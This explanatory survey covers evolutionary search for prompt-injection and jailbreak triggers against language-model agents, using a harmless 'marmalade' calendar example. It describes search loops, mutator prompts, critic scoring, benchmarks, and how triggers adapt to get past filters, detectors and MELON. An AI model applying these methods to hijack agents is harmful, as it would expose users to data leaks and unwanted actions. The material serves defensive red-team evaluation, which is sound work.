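# Evolutionary search for adversarial triggers with language models: mutators, critics and elite selection

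## Adversarial triggers, attackers' access and how attacks are tested

An adversarial trigger is text in a language model's input that makes the model do what an attacker wants. Attackers can write triggers by hand or use a program to search for them. In evolutionary search, the program stores candidate triggers, tries them on the target model, and has a language model rewrite the ones that came closest to working. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with four kinds of attack, including evolutionary search, and broke most of the defences.

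In a harmless example, a user asks an assistant to summarise Thursday's appointments. One is an invitation from outside the company, and its description ends with an instruction to include the word "marmalade" in any summary of the event. If the word appears in the summary, the instruction was a trigger. The person who wrote it never spoke to the assistant and could edit only the description of that one invitation.

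This works because the model receives all its input as a single sequence of text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that only formatting markers in that sequence tell the developer's instructions, the user's request and the calendar data apart. Conventional software gives different kinds of input separate channels, but an agent, meaning a model that can operate tools such as email or a calendar, does not.

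### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get output that the model's developer has prohibited. In an indirect prompt injection, someone else attacks the user by hiding instructions in an email, web page or calendar entry that the agent reads while doing its job. Nasr and colleagues associate jailbreaks mostly with content that endangers the public, and injections with harm to a particular user, such as leaked data or deleted files.

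Direct prompt injection, in which the attacker's own input overrides the developer's instructions, is not always clearly distinguished from jailbreaking. An earlier taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classed jailbreaking as a type of direct injection, which the software developer Simon Willison called a misclassification. Indirect prompt injection is easier to distinguish from jailbreaking because the attacker and the user are different people.

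A jailbreak succeeds if the model complies, but an injection against an agent usually has to produce a tool call. This is a structured request that names a function and its arguments, which the surrounding software then carries out. Suppose the calendar note aims to make the assistant create an entry called "marmalade" at noon on the following Friday. The assistant has to pick the function that creates entries and fill in the right title, date and time. The attack fails if the assistant only promises to add the entry or adds it on the wrong day.

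Hofer and colleagues measured how often agents that intend to follow an injected instruction actually carry it out. They had a language model judge, from an agent's first response, whether the agent meant to follow the instruction, and then checked what the agent did. With the small open model Qwen3-4B as the agent, only 52.3% of the injections that the judge predicted would succeed did so. A weak agent can therefore look secure merely because it fails at the attacker's task. Hofer and colleagues suspect this of another small model, Gemma3-4B, which resisted more injections but also completed fewer of its users' requests.

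### What the attacker can see and compute

Let *x* be the part of the input that the attacker does not control, *t* the trigger and *y* the output the attacker wants. Hofer and colleagues formulate the attacker's problem as choosing *t* to maximize P(*y* | C(*x*, *t*)), where C inserts the trigger at its position in the other text. How much an attacker can learn about this probability depends on access, for which Nasr and colleagues define three levels.

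An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. A gradient describes how a quantity would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The attacker can therefore calculate the probability of *y* and estimate, before trying any replacements, which single-token changes would raise it (a token is a word or word fragment). The best-known attack of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

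The second level is black-box access with output probabilities. The attacker can send any input and see the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens, but not its gradients. The attacker can still compare two wordings of the note when neither is likely to put the target word into the summary. If one wording gives "marmalade" a chance of one in ten thousand and another gives it one in five hundred, the second is better. Without gradients, though, the attacker no longer has advance guidance about which change to try.

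At the third level, the attacker sees only generated text, in this case a summary that either contains the word or does not. The attacker can roughly estimate the probability of success by running the same note many times and counting successes, but this takes many queries. The attacker can also read the output for clues. If a summary says that the invitation "contains an unusual request", the attack has failed, but the attacker learns that the model noticed the line. The evolutionary attack of Nasr and colleagues relies on this kind of evidence, which a second language model converts into a numerical score.

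Real target systems do not always fit one level of access. When Nasr and colleagues attacked defences that put a separate detector around the model, the attack received the detector's confidence score as feedback but only text from the model. Most published work on prompt injection assumes limited access. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 attack papers, 28 of which treated the model as a black box.

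What an attacker knows is separate from what they can access. Hofer and colleagues let their attacker know the agent's tools and prompt format, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They distinguish an attacker who knows the user's exact task from one who needs a single trigger that works across many tasks. Nasr and colleagues also give the attacker plenty of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence can be broken at all. They consider a defence that can be broken in a day on a GPU cluster to offer no real computational security. This is a reasonable standard for judging a defence, but it gives little indication of how often anyone would make the effort to attack a given calendar.

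### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack uses the same trigger or template against every target, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, and they are the most common kind. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated optimisation, but evaluations of defences still relied mainly on hand-written templates.

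A developer can defeat any particular template without making the system much safer, so tests that use only known templates can greatly overstate its security. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes tests on an agent running Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to test it, then developed new attacks for that specific model, and the best of these succeeded in 81% of cases on user tasks they had not worked with. The result supports adapting attacks to the target, but humans led the exercise, so it is not evidence for evolutionary search in particular.

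Many evaluations fall somewhere between the two. Nasr and colleagues criticise defence papers that run a generic optimisation attack with a small computing budget and no adjustment to the defence. Yet they describe search-based methods, including their own, as defence-agnostic, meaning that the procedure stays the same whatever it is attacking. These positions are compatible as long as the search runs against the complete defended system, because the feedback then reflects how the defence responded, and the triggers adapt to the defence without any change to the algorithm. The more recent *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections, builds some diagnosis of the defence into the search loop. A language model first infers from earlier attempts which family of defence is probably active, then writes the next injection in response to a second prompt.

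### AgentDojo and HarmBench

Most of the evidence on evolutionary injection attacks comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces for agents. Its four environments are an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a state, such as stored emails and calendar entries, and tools that the agent uses to read or change that state. A user task is a legitimate request, such as counting and summarising a day's appointments, and an injection task is an attacker's goal. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same environment gives 40 × 6 cases in the workspace, 21 × 5 in Slack, 20 × 7 in travel and 16 × 9 in banking, or 629 in all. Later additions have taken the total above 900.

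Each injection task comes with an ordinary program function that inspects the environment and returns true if the attack succeeded and false if it didn't. For the marmalade entry, such a function would look in the calendar for an item with the right title, date and time. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. The checks can still be wrong. CAISI's staff had to fix bugs in the default scenarios, and Nasr and colleagues used human judges to settle appeals in a competition they ran on AgentDojo tasks.

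AgentDojo also records utility, the share of user tasks that the agent completes. Without that figure, a defence that blocked every incoming email would look perfect. For their automated search, Nasr and colleagues used 80 cases from the workspace, Slack and travel environments. They left out banking, which they considered less realistic for current agents.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for jailbreaks. It contains 510 behaviours that would break laws or widely held norms, 400 of them in text alone and 110 involving images, in seven categories that include cybercrime and misinformation. HarmBench has no environment to inspect, so a classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained for the purpose, judges from the response whether the attack succeeded. Copyright cases use a different technique, which looks for the protected text itself. A clear attempt counts as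 a success even when the content is wrong, so a requested program need not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's willingness from its competence, which AgentDojo's checks do not do.

### Attack success rate and query budget

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tests in which the attacker's goal is met. Studies differ in what they count as one test, and this can affect the ASR more than the attack does. AgentDojo's basic ASR is the share of its cases in which the agent carries out the injected task, normally with one run per case. In the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues, a case counts as broken if the search finds a working trigger within a query budget of 800, where a query is one run of the target system.

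In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show that repetition alone can produce a high success rate. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, at least one of *K* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, a number taken from a published jailbreak study, the result is 98%. They also ran harmful requests without any jailbreak 50 times each on Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes its output highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success.

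The formula does not work for success rates averaged across tasks. When CAISI tried five injection tasks 25 times each, the mean success rate rose from 57% to 80%. With the same 57% chance per attempt on every task, it would have reached practically 100%, so some of the tasks must have been close to impossible for the attack however often it ran. Low success rates can still lead to breaches over many attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which participants broke all 13 models, although only 0.5% to 8.5% of the roughly 272,000 attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

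A static attack with one try per case differs from a search with 800 in adaptation and persistence, and the gap between their ASRs reflects both. Repeating the static attack 800 times per case would help to separate the two effects. Comparisons between search methods also need matched query budgets. *Learning to Inject* (2026) compares a reinforcement-learning attack with evolutionary search and other optimisers, and gives them all equivalent budgets. Without this matching, budgets can differ greatly. GCG in its original form uses 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total, to produce a 20-token suffix. These queries are not equivalent to the 800 above, because a GCG query evaluates the model once on a short text, whereas an AgentDojo query runs an agent through a whole task.

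Judge errors also distort ASR. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of the attacks succeed against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so the measured ASR averages 46% for one and 60% for the other.

### Why text invites evolutionary search

Evolutionary algorithms take their vocabulary from biology. The population is the set of candidates that the algorithm currently holds. It selects some of them as parents, and a mutator, here usually a language model, turns these into offspring, which are new candidates that resemble their parents but differ in some respect. Each offspring receives a score, which the wider literature calls fitness. The best candidate so far is the elite, and the algorithm keeps it for further use. (The full procedure has more parts, including several elites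 at once.)

In the calendar example, the population might hold two notes. The first scores 1 out of 10 because the assistant ignores it. The second scores 5 because the assistant mentions that the organiser wanted a certain word in the summary but doesn't use the word. The algorithm picks the second note as a parent, the mutator rephrases it in several ways, and one of the offspring gets the assistant to include "marmalade" in the summary.

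Methods of this kind suit text because text is discrete. An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier can follow the gradient by making tiny changes to pixels, but words can't be changed by such small amounts. Gradient attacks on language models have to compute a direction in the continuous space in which the model represents tokens and then switch to an actual token, which may not produce the predicted improvement. Nasr and colleagues add that small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour greatly and unpredictably, and they regard current gradient attacks on language models as unreliable. In a test on two of the AgentDojo environments, Hofer and colleagues found that GCG did about as well when random proposals replaced its gradient-guided ones.

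A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different sequences of 20 tokens, far too many to test them all. An evolutionary search tests a tiny fraction of them and concentrates its queries near candidates that have already had some effect, so it needs neither gradients nor probabilities, but it does need a graded score. If the only feedback is success or failure, all failed candidates tie at zero, the algorithm has no basis for choosing one parent over another, and the search is little better than random guessing until the first success.

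## The search loop, step by step

With a graded score, the attacker's objective changes slightly from the one given earlier. Let *r* be the target system's response to the input C(*x*, *t*), and let *s*(*r*) be a score that rises as the response gets closer to what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise E[*s*(*r*)] over all texts *t*, using at most *B* queries,

where E is the average over the random variation in the target's responses and *B* is the query budget. If *s* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected score is simply the probability of success, which was the earlier objective.

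The attacker never observes this average. One query gives one response, and the same calendar note might score 7 on one run and 3 on the next. Running every candidate ten times would give better estimates, but a budget of 800 queries would then cover only 80 candidates. An attacker who needs just one success has little reason to repeat runs, because a trigger that works on one run in five can still end the search. Calls to the mutator and the critic do not count towards *B*, though they take time and cost money.

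*Learning to Inject* also works within a query budget, but it uses reinforcement learning to adjust the weights of a model that writes triggers, raising the expected reward of the model's output. An evolutionary search keeps the weights fixed and looks for a single good trigger.

### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop of four steps: propose, score, select and update. The description is broad enough to cover gradient attacks, reinforcement learning and people. A human red-teamer proposes a new text by typing it, watches the agent's tool calls, keeps the versions that worked and revises them. In an evolutionary search, the loop looks roughly like this:

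```
database = starting candidates with their scores
parents  = sample(database)

repeat until a candidate succeeds or the query budget runs out:
    PROPOSE   offspring = mutator(goal, parents)
    SCORE     for each candidate in offspring:
                  response = target_system(candidate)      # one query
                  feedback, score = critic(goal, response)
    SELECT    elites = best candidate so far in each cell
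    UPDATE    add offspring, scores and feedback to database
              parents = sample(database)
```

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The attacker's goal, and the parents with their scores and feedback | New candidates |
| Score | A candidate and the target system's response to it | Written feedback, a number, and the result of the success check |
| Select | The new scores and the current elites | A revised set of elites |
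| Update | The old database, the new candidates and the revised elites | A new database, and parents for the next round |

The last two steps overlap. Nasr and colleagues count the choice of parents as part of the update, although it is also a form of selection. Each candidate faces two decisions: whether it becomes an elite, and whether the mutator will receive it as an example. A candidate that does not become an elite can still be chosen by chance as an example.

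Each candidate keeps its written feedback through all four steps. A score of 5 means that a note did moderately well. The feedback might also include that the assistant mentioned the organiser's request but did not act on it, which gives the mutator a specific problem to work on.

Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence is not robust if any adaptive version of this loop breaks it. Surviving one search does not show that a defence is robust, because a better search may still break it.

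### The configuration in *The Attacker Moves Second*

The attack has a controller, a mutator and a scorer. Nasr and colleagues based the controller on OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code. It keeps candidates in several islands and uses MAP-Elites, which here means a grid of cells defined by the candidates' length and diversity, with at most one elite per cell. At every iteration the controller draws a few past attempts, some of them elites and some random, and passes them to the mutator.

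The mutator is Gemini 2.5 Pro with its thinking budget at the maximum, and it produces eight candidates per iteration. Its system prompt explains the task, including the tool calls that the attacker wants the agent to make, and stays the same throughout the search. Another language model drafted this prompt, and the researchers edited it by hand. Past attempts change at each step, so they go into the user messages, which lets the researchers cache the system prompt and pay less for it.

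Nasr and colleagues use the word "score" for any feedback the attacker can observe, including the target model's text and the results of its tool calls. A separate critic model turns this feedback into a number from 1 to 10. The search stores the text and the number with the candidate, and the mutator receives both if the controller later picks that candidate as an example.

Each iteration runs eight candidates once each, so the budget of 800 queries allows 100 iterations. Most searches used far fewer queries, and progress levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, or roughly 12 to 25 iterations. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence, the successful searches took a median of 13 queries to find their first working trigger, which would put the typical success in the second batch of eight. The slowest combination, GPT-5 Mini protected by a defence called MELON, took a median of 110 queries.

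These figures suggest that the search involves little evolution on easy targets. A strong mutator writes eight attempts, reads the results and writes eight more. Islands and grids can hardly matter in so short a run, although they may in longer ones. Nasr and colleagues seem to hold a similar view, writing that they did not expect the choice of algorithm to have a large effect. They tried a simple evolutionary algorithm with a single database, found that islands with MAP-Elites did better in a few settings, and kept the islands version without tuning it.

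Each scenario got one search, with no restarts. Nasr and colleagues report high variance between runs and think several independent searches would do considerably better than one. They also suspect that extra queries would help more if used for parallel attempts than for further iterations of the same sequence.

Other researchers cannot repeat the attack exactly, because the code is not public. *Learning to Inject* rebuilt it from the written description and had to choose the number of islands, how to divide the grid and the starting candidates. It used five islands, each with a 3 × 3 grid. In its scaled-down version, with a small mutator and 260 queries, a search took one and a half to two hours per case. The choice of starting candidates could make a difference over short runs. *AutoDojo* seeds its own loop with triggers from existing attacks, and its comparison with other methods gave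 every attack a budget equal to only six *AutoDojo* iterations.

*Learning to Inject* also objects to the original design's assumption that the attacker can read the target model's full output. Someone who plants a line in a calendar invitation would not normally see the summary the assistant writes for its user. In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give their adaptive attacker the same view of the agent's inputs and outputs as a stress test, but concede that such an attacker is unlikely in practice. The assumption is easier to defend if the attacker runs the search on a private copy of the agent and uses only the finished trigger on the real one, but then the trigger has to work on a system it was not optimised against.

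### From evolving programs to evolving text

The attack grew out of early trials that two of the paper's co-authors ran with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a loop with almost the same parts. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that returns one or more numbers to maximise. The system samples a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores. A language model proposes a change to the parent. The system applies the change, evaluates the new program and adds it to the database.

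AlphaEvolve used this approach to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method, known since 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also produced a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's data centres.

OpenEvolve makes the same kind of loop available to anyone. Its evaluator can return text, such as an error message or a language model's comment, as well as numbers, and the next prompt automatically includes that text. A trigger search can return the target system's response this way. OpenEvolve also includes an example that evolves prompts instead of code, so adapting it from programs to triggers takes little new software.

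*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use in mathematics, divides the system into a generator, which introduces variation, and an evaluator, which measures fitness. The generator changes little when it produces triggers instead of programs. AlphaEvolve usually prompts the language model for edits to marked passages of code, since programs can run to hundreds of lines, while a mutator can easily rewrite a whole trigger. Because programs may crash, AlphaEvolve first runs them on small test cases to remove the faulty ones. Triggers don't need this check, since they cannot crash and any text that fits in the calendar entry is a valid candidate.

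The evaluator changes much more. AlphaEvolve scores a matrix algorithm with a program that counts the multiplications and checks that the answer is exact. Novikov and colleagues say that scoring by program lets AlphaEvolve largely avoid the language model's hallucinations and keep evolving over many steps. An attacker can check for complete success just as reliably, at least on AgentDojo, but has no comparable check for a near miss, so the critic judges it instead. AlphaEvolve can also use such judgments, but mainly for qualities that are hard to check with a program, such as a solution's simplicity.

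An inaccurate critic can therefore misdirect the search. For example, if the critic gives high scores whenever the assistant discusses the hidden request at length, the search will favour notes that provoke discussion, including notes that make the assistant warn its user. The success check still prevents the search from reporting a false success, but the queries used on bad parents are wasted.

AlphaEvolve and the trigger search of Nasr and colleagues also differ in what they evolve. On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved a search program rather than the solution itself, gave that program a fixed amount of time (1,000 seconds, for example) and scored the best solution it found. The trigger search evolves the text directly, which is closer to classical evolutionary algorithms. An attacker can also stop at the first trigger that works, whereas a mathematician would still welcome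 a better solution.

Novikov and colleagues tested whether the evolutionary part of AlphaEvolve improved its results. They gave the language model the same starting program every time, instead of programs from the growing database, and results became clearly worse on both test problems. This is good evidence that evolution helps when programs have exact scores and the search runs for thousands of samples. It is weaker evidence that evolution helps find triggers, where the scores are noisy and many searches end within a few iterations. A comparable test for triggers would give the mutator the same starting trigger in every round and use as many queries as the evolutionary search.

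### A harmless search over two generations

The marmalade note can show how candidates move through the database. To keep the example small, there is one island, the mutator writes three candidates at a time instead of eight, and the grid has three cells: short notes (under 100 characters), medium notes (100 to 299) and long notes (300 or more). The database records every candidate, and each cell has one elite. The lengths and scores are invented.

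| Generation | Candidate | Parents | Length | Score | Effect on the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | none | 70 | 2 | Becomes the short elite |
| 1 | B | A | 90 | 1 | Joins the record; A remains the short elite |
| 1 | C | A | 180 | 5 | Becomes the medium elite |
| 1 | D | A | 420 | 3 | Becomes the long elite |
| 2 | E | C and D | 160 | 4 | Joins the record; C remains the medium elite |
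| 2 | F | C and D | 210 | 7 | Replaces C as the medium elite |
| 2 | G | C and D | 80 | 10 | Replaces A as the short elite; the search ends |

The search starts with candidate A, which has almost no effect. The summary lists the meeting but leaves out the note. A is the only candidate, so it becomes the parent of the first generation. B does even worse. C makes the assistant report that the organiser would like a certain word in the summary, but the word itself does not appear. D produces only a vague mention of "a long note from the organiser", but no other candidate occupies the long cell, so D becomes an elite with a score of 3.

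For the second generation, the controller picks C because it has the highest score, and D by random draw. The mutator receives both notes with their scores and the critic's comments, and writes three new notes. E does worse. F gets the assistant to ask whether the user would like the organiser's word included. With G, the summary contains "marmalade", so the success check returns true and the search stops after seven queries.

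G is short, although one of its parents, D, is the longest note in the database. The mutator may have taken D's approach and expressed it in far fewer words. A search that kept only the best candidate would have discarded D after the first generation and might have continued refining C. In a real search, however, D could just as easily have been a waste of queries.

### What "defence-agnostic" means

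The same assistant now has a filter in front of it that deletes command-like sentences from invitations. The attacker restarts the search with the same mutator, critic, grid and budget, and gives the mutator no information about the filter.

Candidate C, which scored 5 before, now scores 1 because the filter removes its request before the assistant reads it. D describes the organiser's custom without giving a command, so it passes the filter and scores 3 again. D is now the best candidate, so the controller is more likely to choose it as a parent, and later candidates will tend to resemble it. If the feedback includes the filter's verdict, the mutator also gets a written hint about why C failed.

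Nasr and colleagues call search methods defence-agnostic in the sense that the defence influences the triggers only through scores and feedback. The term describes the algorithm, but a trigger it finds may still be highly specific to one defence and useless against another.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, give some examples of this adaptation. They ran a search built on OpenEvolve, with the default settings of Nasr and colleagues, against four kinds of defence, and present one successful trigger for each:

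- Against defences that mark outside content as data, the trigger posed as urgent data that needed processing.
- Against filters, it replaced commands with descriptive phrases.
- Against defences that rely on a hidden test, it told the agent to complete its usual checks first.
- Against a model trained to ignore injections, it took the form of a story about something already under way.

Each of these fits the weakness of the defence it defeated, but they are single examples chosen as illustrations. The attacker's goal also differed between them, which may explain some of the variation in wording. Nasr and colleagues noticed no such pattern for defences that only add instructions or markers to the prompt. Much the same types of trigger worked with or without these defences, since a search does not need to adapt to a defence that barely affects the scores.

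An attacker can also give the mutator a description of the defence. Nasr and colleagues tried this with MELON, which runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON flags it as the result of an injection. Without any description of MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases with Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, using triggers that happened to take effect only in the first run. When the researchers gave the mutator full knowledge of MELON, it quickly produced triggers with separate instructions for the two runs, and the success rate rose to 95%. The loop was the same in both experiments, but only the first was strictly defence-agnostic, because the mutator in the second had information that did not come from queries.

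Feedback can guide the search only if the response depends on the trigger. Some defences make the agent commit to a sequence of actions before it reads any outside content, so in many tasks no wording of the calendar note could add a tool call. Nasr and colleagues did not test these defences because the attack was bound to fail in most of the scenarios they selected.

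## How new candidates are proposed: random edits, crossover and language-model mutators

If a new candidate scores higher than its parent with probability *q*, the search needs 1/*q* queries on average for each improvement. A budget of 800 queries therefore allows about eight improvements when *q* is 1% and about 160 when *q* is 20%. Early attacks on text changed candidates more or less at random and needed many queries because *q* was low. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models that read earlier attempts before writing the next one.

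### Random edits and crossover

Nasr and colleagues list edits to characters, words and sentences among the ways a search can produce new candidates. In a calendar note that contains "please mention marmalade", a character edit might turn "please" into "plaese", a word edit might replace it with "kindly", and a sentence edit might move the request to the end of the note or turn it into a question. Character edits can get a word past a filter that looks for exact matches, but they rarely change what the note means. Sentence edits change more at once, so they are more likely to affect the assistant's behaviour, for better or worse.

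The simplest way to use such edits is random search. The program makes one random edit, runs the target and keeps the edit only if the score rises. Because it holds a single candidate and never accepts a lower score, it can get stuck on a note that no single edit improves. It also needs a sensitive score. If a critic gives whole numbers from 1 to 10, most one-word edits will leave the score unchanged and provide no information to guide the search.

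Output probabilities are more useful here because they register very small improvements. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a paper on an evolutionary jailbreak system, describes a 2024 attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion that runs random search on a suffix and uses the target's probabilities as the score. The attack reached an ASR of 100% on several models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, but it used up to 10,000 queries for each harmful request. That many queries is practical for short replies from a chat model, but hardly for an agent that has to work through a whole task on every query. The attack also attached the suffix to a template that the researchers had written by hand for each model, so random edits explain only part of its success.

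Random edits can also break attacks on agents, because an injection often has to contain an exact value, such as an email address. If the address takes up 20 of a note's 200 characters, a random character edit damages it 10% of the time, and the address survives ten such edits only 35% of the time. *AutoDojo* avoids the problem by telling its mutator which values must appear unchanged.

Crossover builds a new candidate from parts of two parents. One calendar note might give a convincing reason why the organiser collects unusual words, while another states clearly where the word belongs in the summary. A child that combines the two could do better than either parent. But a program that cuts each note at a random point does so without regard to which parts are useful, so it may join two unrelated half-sentences or lose the word "marmalade" altogether.

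### Genetic word substitution and AutoDAN

Researchers used genetic algorithms to fool text classifiers before chatbots became common. In *Red Teaming Language Model Detectors with Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2023) adapted a 2018 genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues to attack detectors of AI-written text. They wanted machine-written passages to pass as human-written, so the altered text was not a trigger in the sense used here, but the search had the same parts as a trigger search.

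The initial population consists of copies of a passage with random words replaced. In each generation, the copies with the lowest detection scores become elites, and crossover between elites produces the next generation. The goal is to minimise the detector's score *f* while changing no more than a fixed share of the passage's *m* words, each to one of at most *n* substitutes.

Older versions of the algorithm took synonyms from a list and needed a separate language model to check that they fitted the sentence. Shi and colleagues instead asked ChatGPT or LLaMA for substitutes that suited the context. For "exciting" in a sentence about medical findings, ChatGPT's suggestions included "thrilling" and "inspiring". Random choice and the detector's score then determined which substitutions to combine.

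This still leaves about 1.16 million possible versions of a 20-word note, given ten substitutes for each word and at most three replacements. But they all make the same point in the same order, because the substitutes have to preserve the meaning. That suits an attack on a detector that responds to style, but an attacker whose calendar note needs a different pretext will not find one by trying synonyms. Shi and colleagues also tried a freer search, in which the language model wrote style instructions and sample passages to imitate, and the program searched for the combination that the detector caught least often.

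AutoDAN, by Liu and colleagues (2023), applied a genetic algorithm to jailbreaks. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, it mutates prompts at both the word and sentence level, needs white-box access, and produces jailbreaks that are harder to spot than GCG's. They also reproduce HarmBench results in which AutoDAN succeeded on 88.5% of behaviours against Mistral 7B but only 0.5% against Llama 2 7B.

### PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzzer

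Other jailbreak attacks of 2023 gave the language model a larger role. In PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, an attacker model drafts a prompt, then uses the target's refusal to assess what went wrong and revise the prompt. It repeats this a few times, each time building on the previous revision. PAIR runs many of these sequences in parallel and shares no information between them. It often succeeds within about twenty queries per request.

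TAP, by Mehrotra and colleagues, branches a line of attempts by having an attacker model write several variations of a prompt. To save queries, the search discards variations that have drifted off topic before sending the rest to the target. An evaluator model scores the target's answers, and the search drops the less promising branches. REPRO uses a similar filter, in which the mutator reviews each of its own candidates and keeps, revises or rejects it.

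GPTFuzzer, by Yu and colleagues, takes its method from software testing, where a fuzzer feeds a program many altered inputs to find ones that make it fail. It starts from existing jailbreak templates, texts with a slot for the harmful request, and mutates them with randomly chosen operators. A template that works can be reused for many requests, whereas PAIR and TAP start over for each one.

Later systems kept many of these methods but added more memory and better ways to allocate queries. AgentVigil (2025) mutates injection templates for agents and uses Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on branches that have done well while still trying others. AutoDAN-Turbo (2025) builds a library of strategies that it keeps between sessions. In IterInject (2026), the mutator receives the full search history, with a diagnosis of each failure based on the agent's tool calls and response.

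The 2023 attacks have become much less effective as targets have improved. In *EvoFlint*, Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) ran TAP on 159 HarmBench behaviours, and it succeeded on 51.6% of them against GPT-4o, but only 8.8% against GPT-5.4 and 3.1% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their own system, which evolves plans for conversations of up to ten turns, reached 98.7%, 59.7% and 35.8% against the same three models. Part of this gap comes from the longer conversations. X-Teaming, an earlier attack that also plans over several turns but keeps no evolving archive, reached 62.3%, 17.4% and 20.2%, although its runs on the two newer models were incomplete. The attacks ran in their standard configurations, without matched budgets, so the remaining gap can't be attributed to evolution alone.

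### What the mutator receives

A mutator can learn from past attempts only what its prompt includes about them, which varies between attacks. In the attack of Nasr and colleagues, the fixed system prompt describes the task and the required tool calls, gives the model a role and an output format, explains the feedback it will receive, and adds some tips and rules.

| Attack | Past attempts in the prompt | Feedback on them | Output of one step |
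|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | A sample of elites and random candidates | The target's output and a score from 1 to 10 | Eight candidates |
| Hofer and colleagues, TAP adapted to agents | The history of one branch | A score from 1 to 10, the agent's full reply, its tool calls, and standard advice for that level of performance | Variations on that branch |
| *AutoDojo* | The five best candidates and a short record of recent steps | The number of successes | One candidate |
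| Qiao and colleagues, guided mutation | One parent | Success rate, highest severity reached and the full transcript | One revised plan |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed | One parent | An analysis of what worked, what failed and which defence seems active | Several candidates |

*AutoDojo* gets the least feedback but uses it in the most structured way. The diagnosis step separates partial successes from complete failures and suggests reasons for each. The writing step must then change one element of the best candidate, combine two candidates that partly work, or adapt one to the surrounding document. Changing one element at a time makes the next score easier to interpret. If a mutator rewrites the pretext, tone and format of the calendar note together and the score falls, there is no way to tell which change lowered it.

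Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the mutator should see full transcripts or summaries. Qiao and colleagues include the raw transcript because a summary can lose the wording that shows where an attempt went wrong, such as an abrupt change of subject that made the target suspicious. They consider this essential but report no experiment that replaces the transcripts with summaries. After each generation, a separate model in their system also condenses the conversations into one to three observations about the target. The system scores these observations by whether results improve in the next generation and gives the best ones to later mutators.

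REPRO processes feedback more heavily, sorting each refusal into one of six types and recommending ways to respond. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this component by removing it and running the attack on 50 of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. The success rate stayed at 100% against GPT-4o mini and fell from 98% to 94%, or two requests, against Llama 3.3 70B. These results give little support for the elaborate analysis, but the researchers did not test full transcripts as an alternative.

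Giving the mutator more information can even make its proposals worse. *AutoDojo* reached an ASR of 28.0% against a GPT-4o mini agent with PIGuard, a classifier that removes suspected injections from incoming text. A second version also gave the mutator the reason each attempt had failed and PIGuard's internal scores, and the ASR fell to 23.4%, or about 18 fewer successes in 389 cases. The paper attributes the drop to the mutator concentrating on passing the filter and writing text that no longer influenced the agent. The comparison uses single runs of a six-iteration search. Nasr and colleagues also gave their mutator the detectors' scores, but their search had a much larger budget and got past most detectors.

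### Guided and unguided mutation

Qiao and colleagues use a language model to produce new conversation plans in four ways. In guided mutation, which they call targeted, the model starts from one parent plan and its transcript, looks for the point where the conversation failed and revises the plan to address it. In unguided mutation, the model writes a creative variation on a parent without seeing its results. In crossover, it combines stages from two plans and rewrites the transitions between them. The fourth operator creates a plan from scratch, given only the category of harm and sometimes the stored observations about the target. By default, each type of mutation produces 35% of new plans, crossover produces 20% and the fourth operator produces 10%. Each generation adds 15 new plans per category.

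A third of the proposals are made without access to the results because a guided mutator tends to fix whatever went wrong last. If the assistant ignored a calendar note at the end of a long description, guided mutation will probably move the note to the beginning. If the note failed because its pretext is implausible, moving it will not help, but an unguided rewrite may find a better pretext. Qiao and colleagues say that the exact shares matter little, but they give no results for other shares or for the system without one of the operators.

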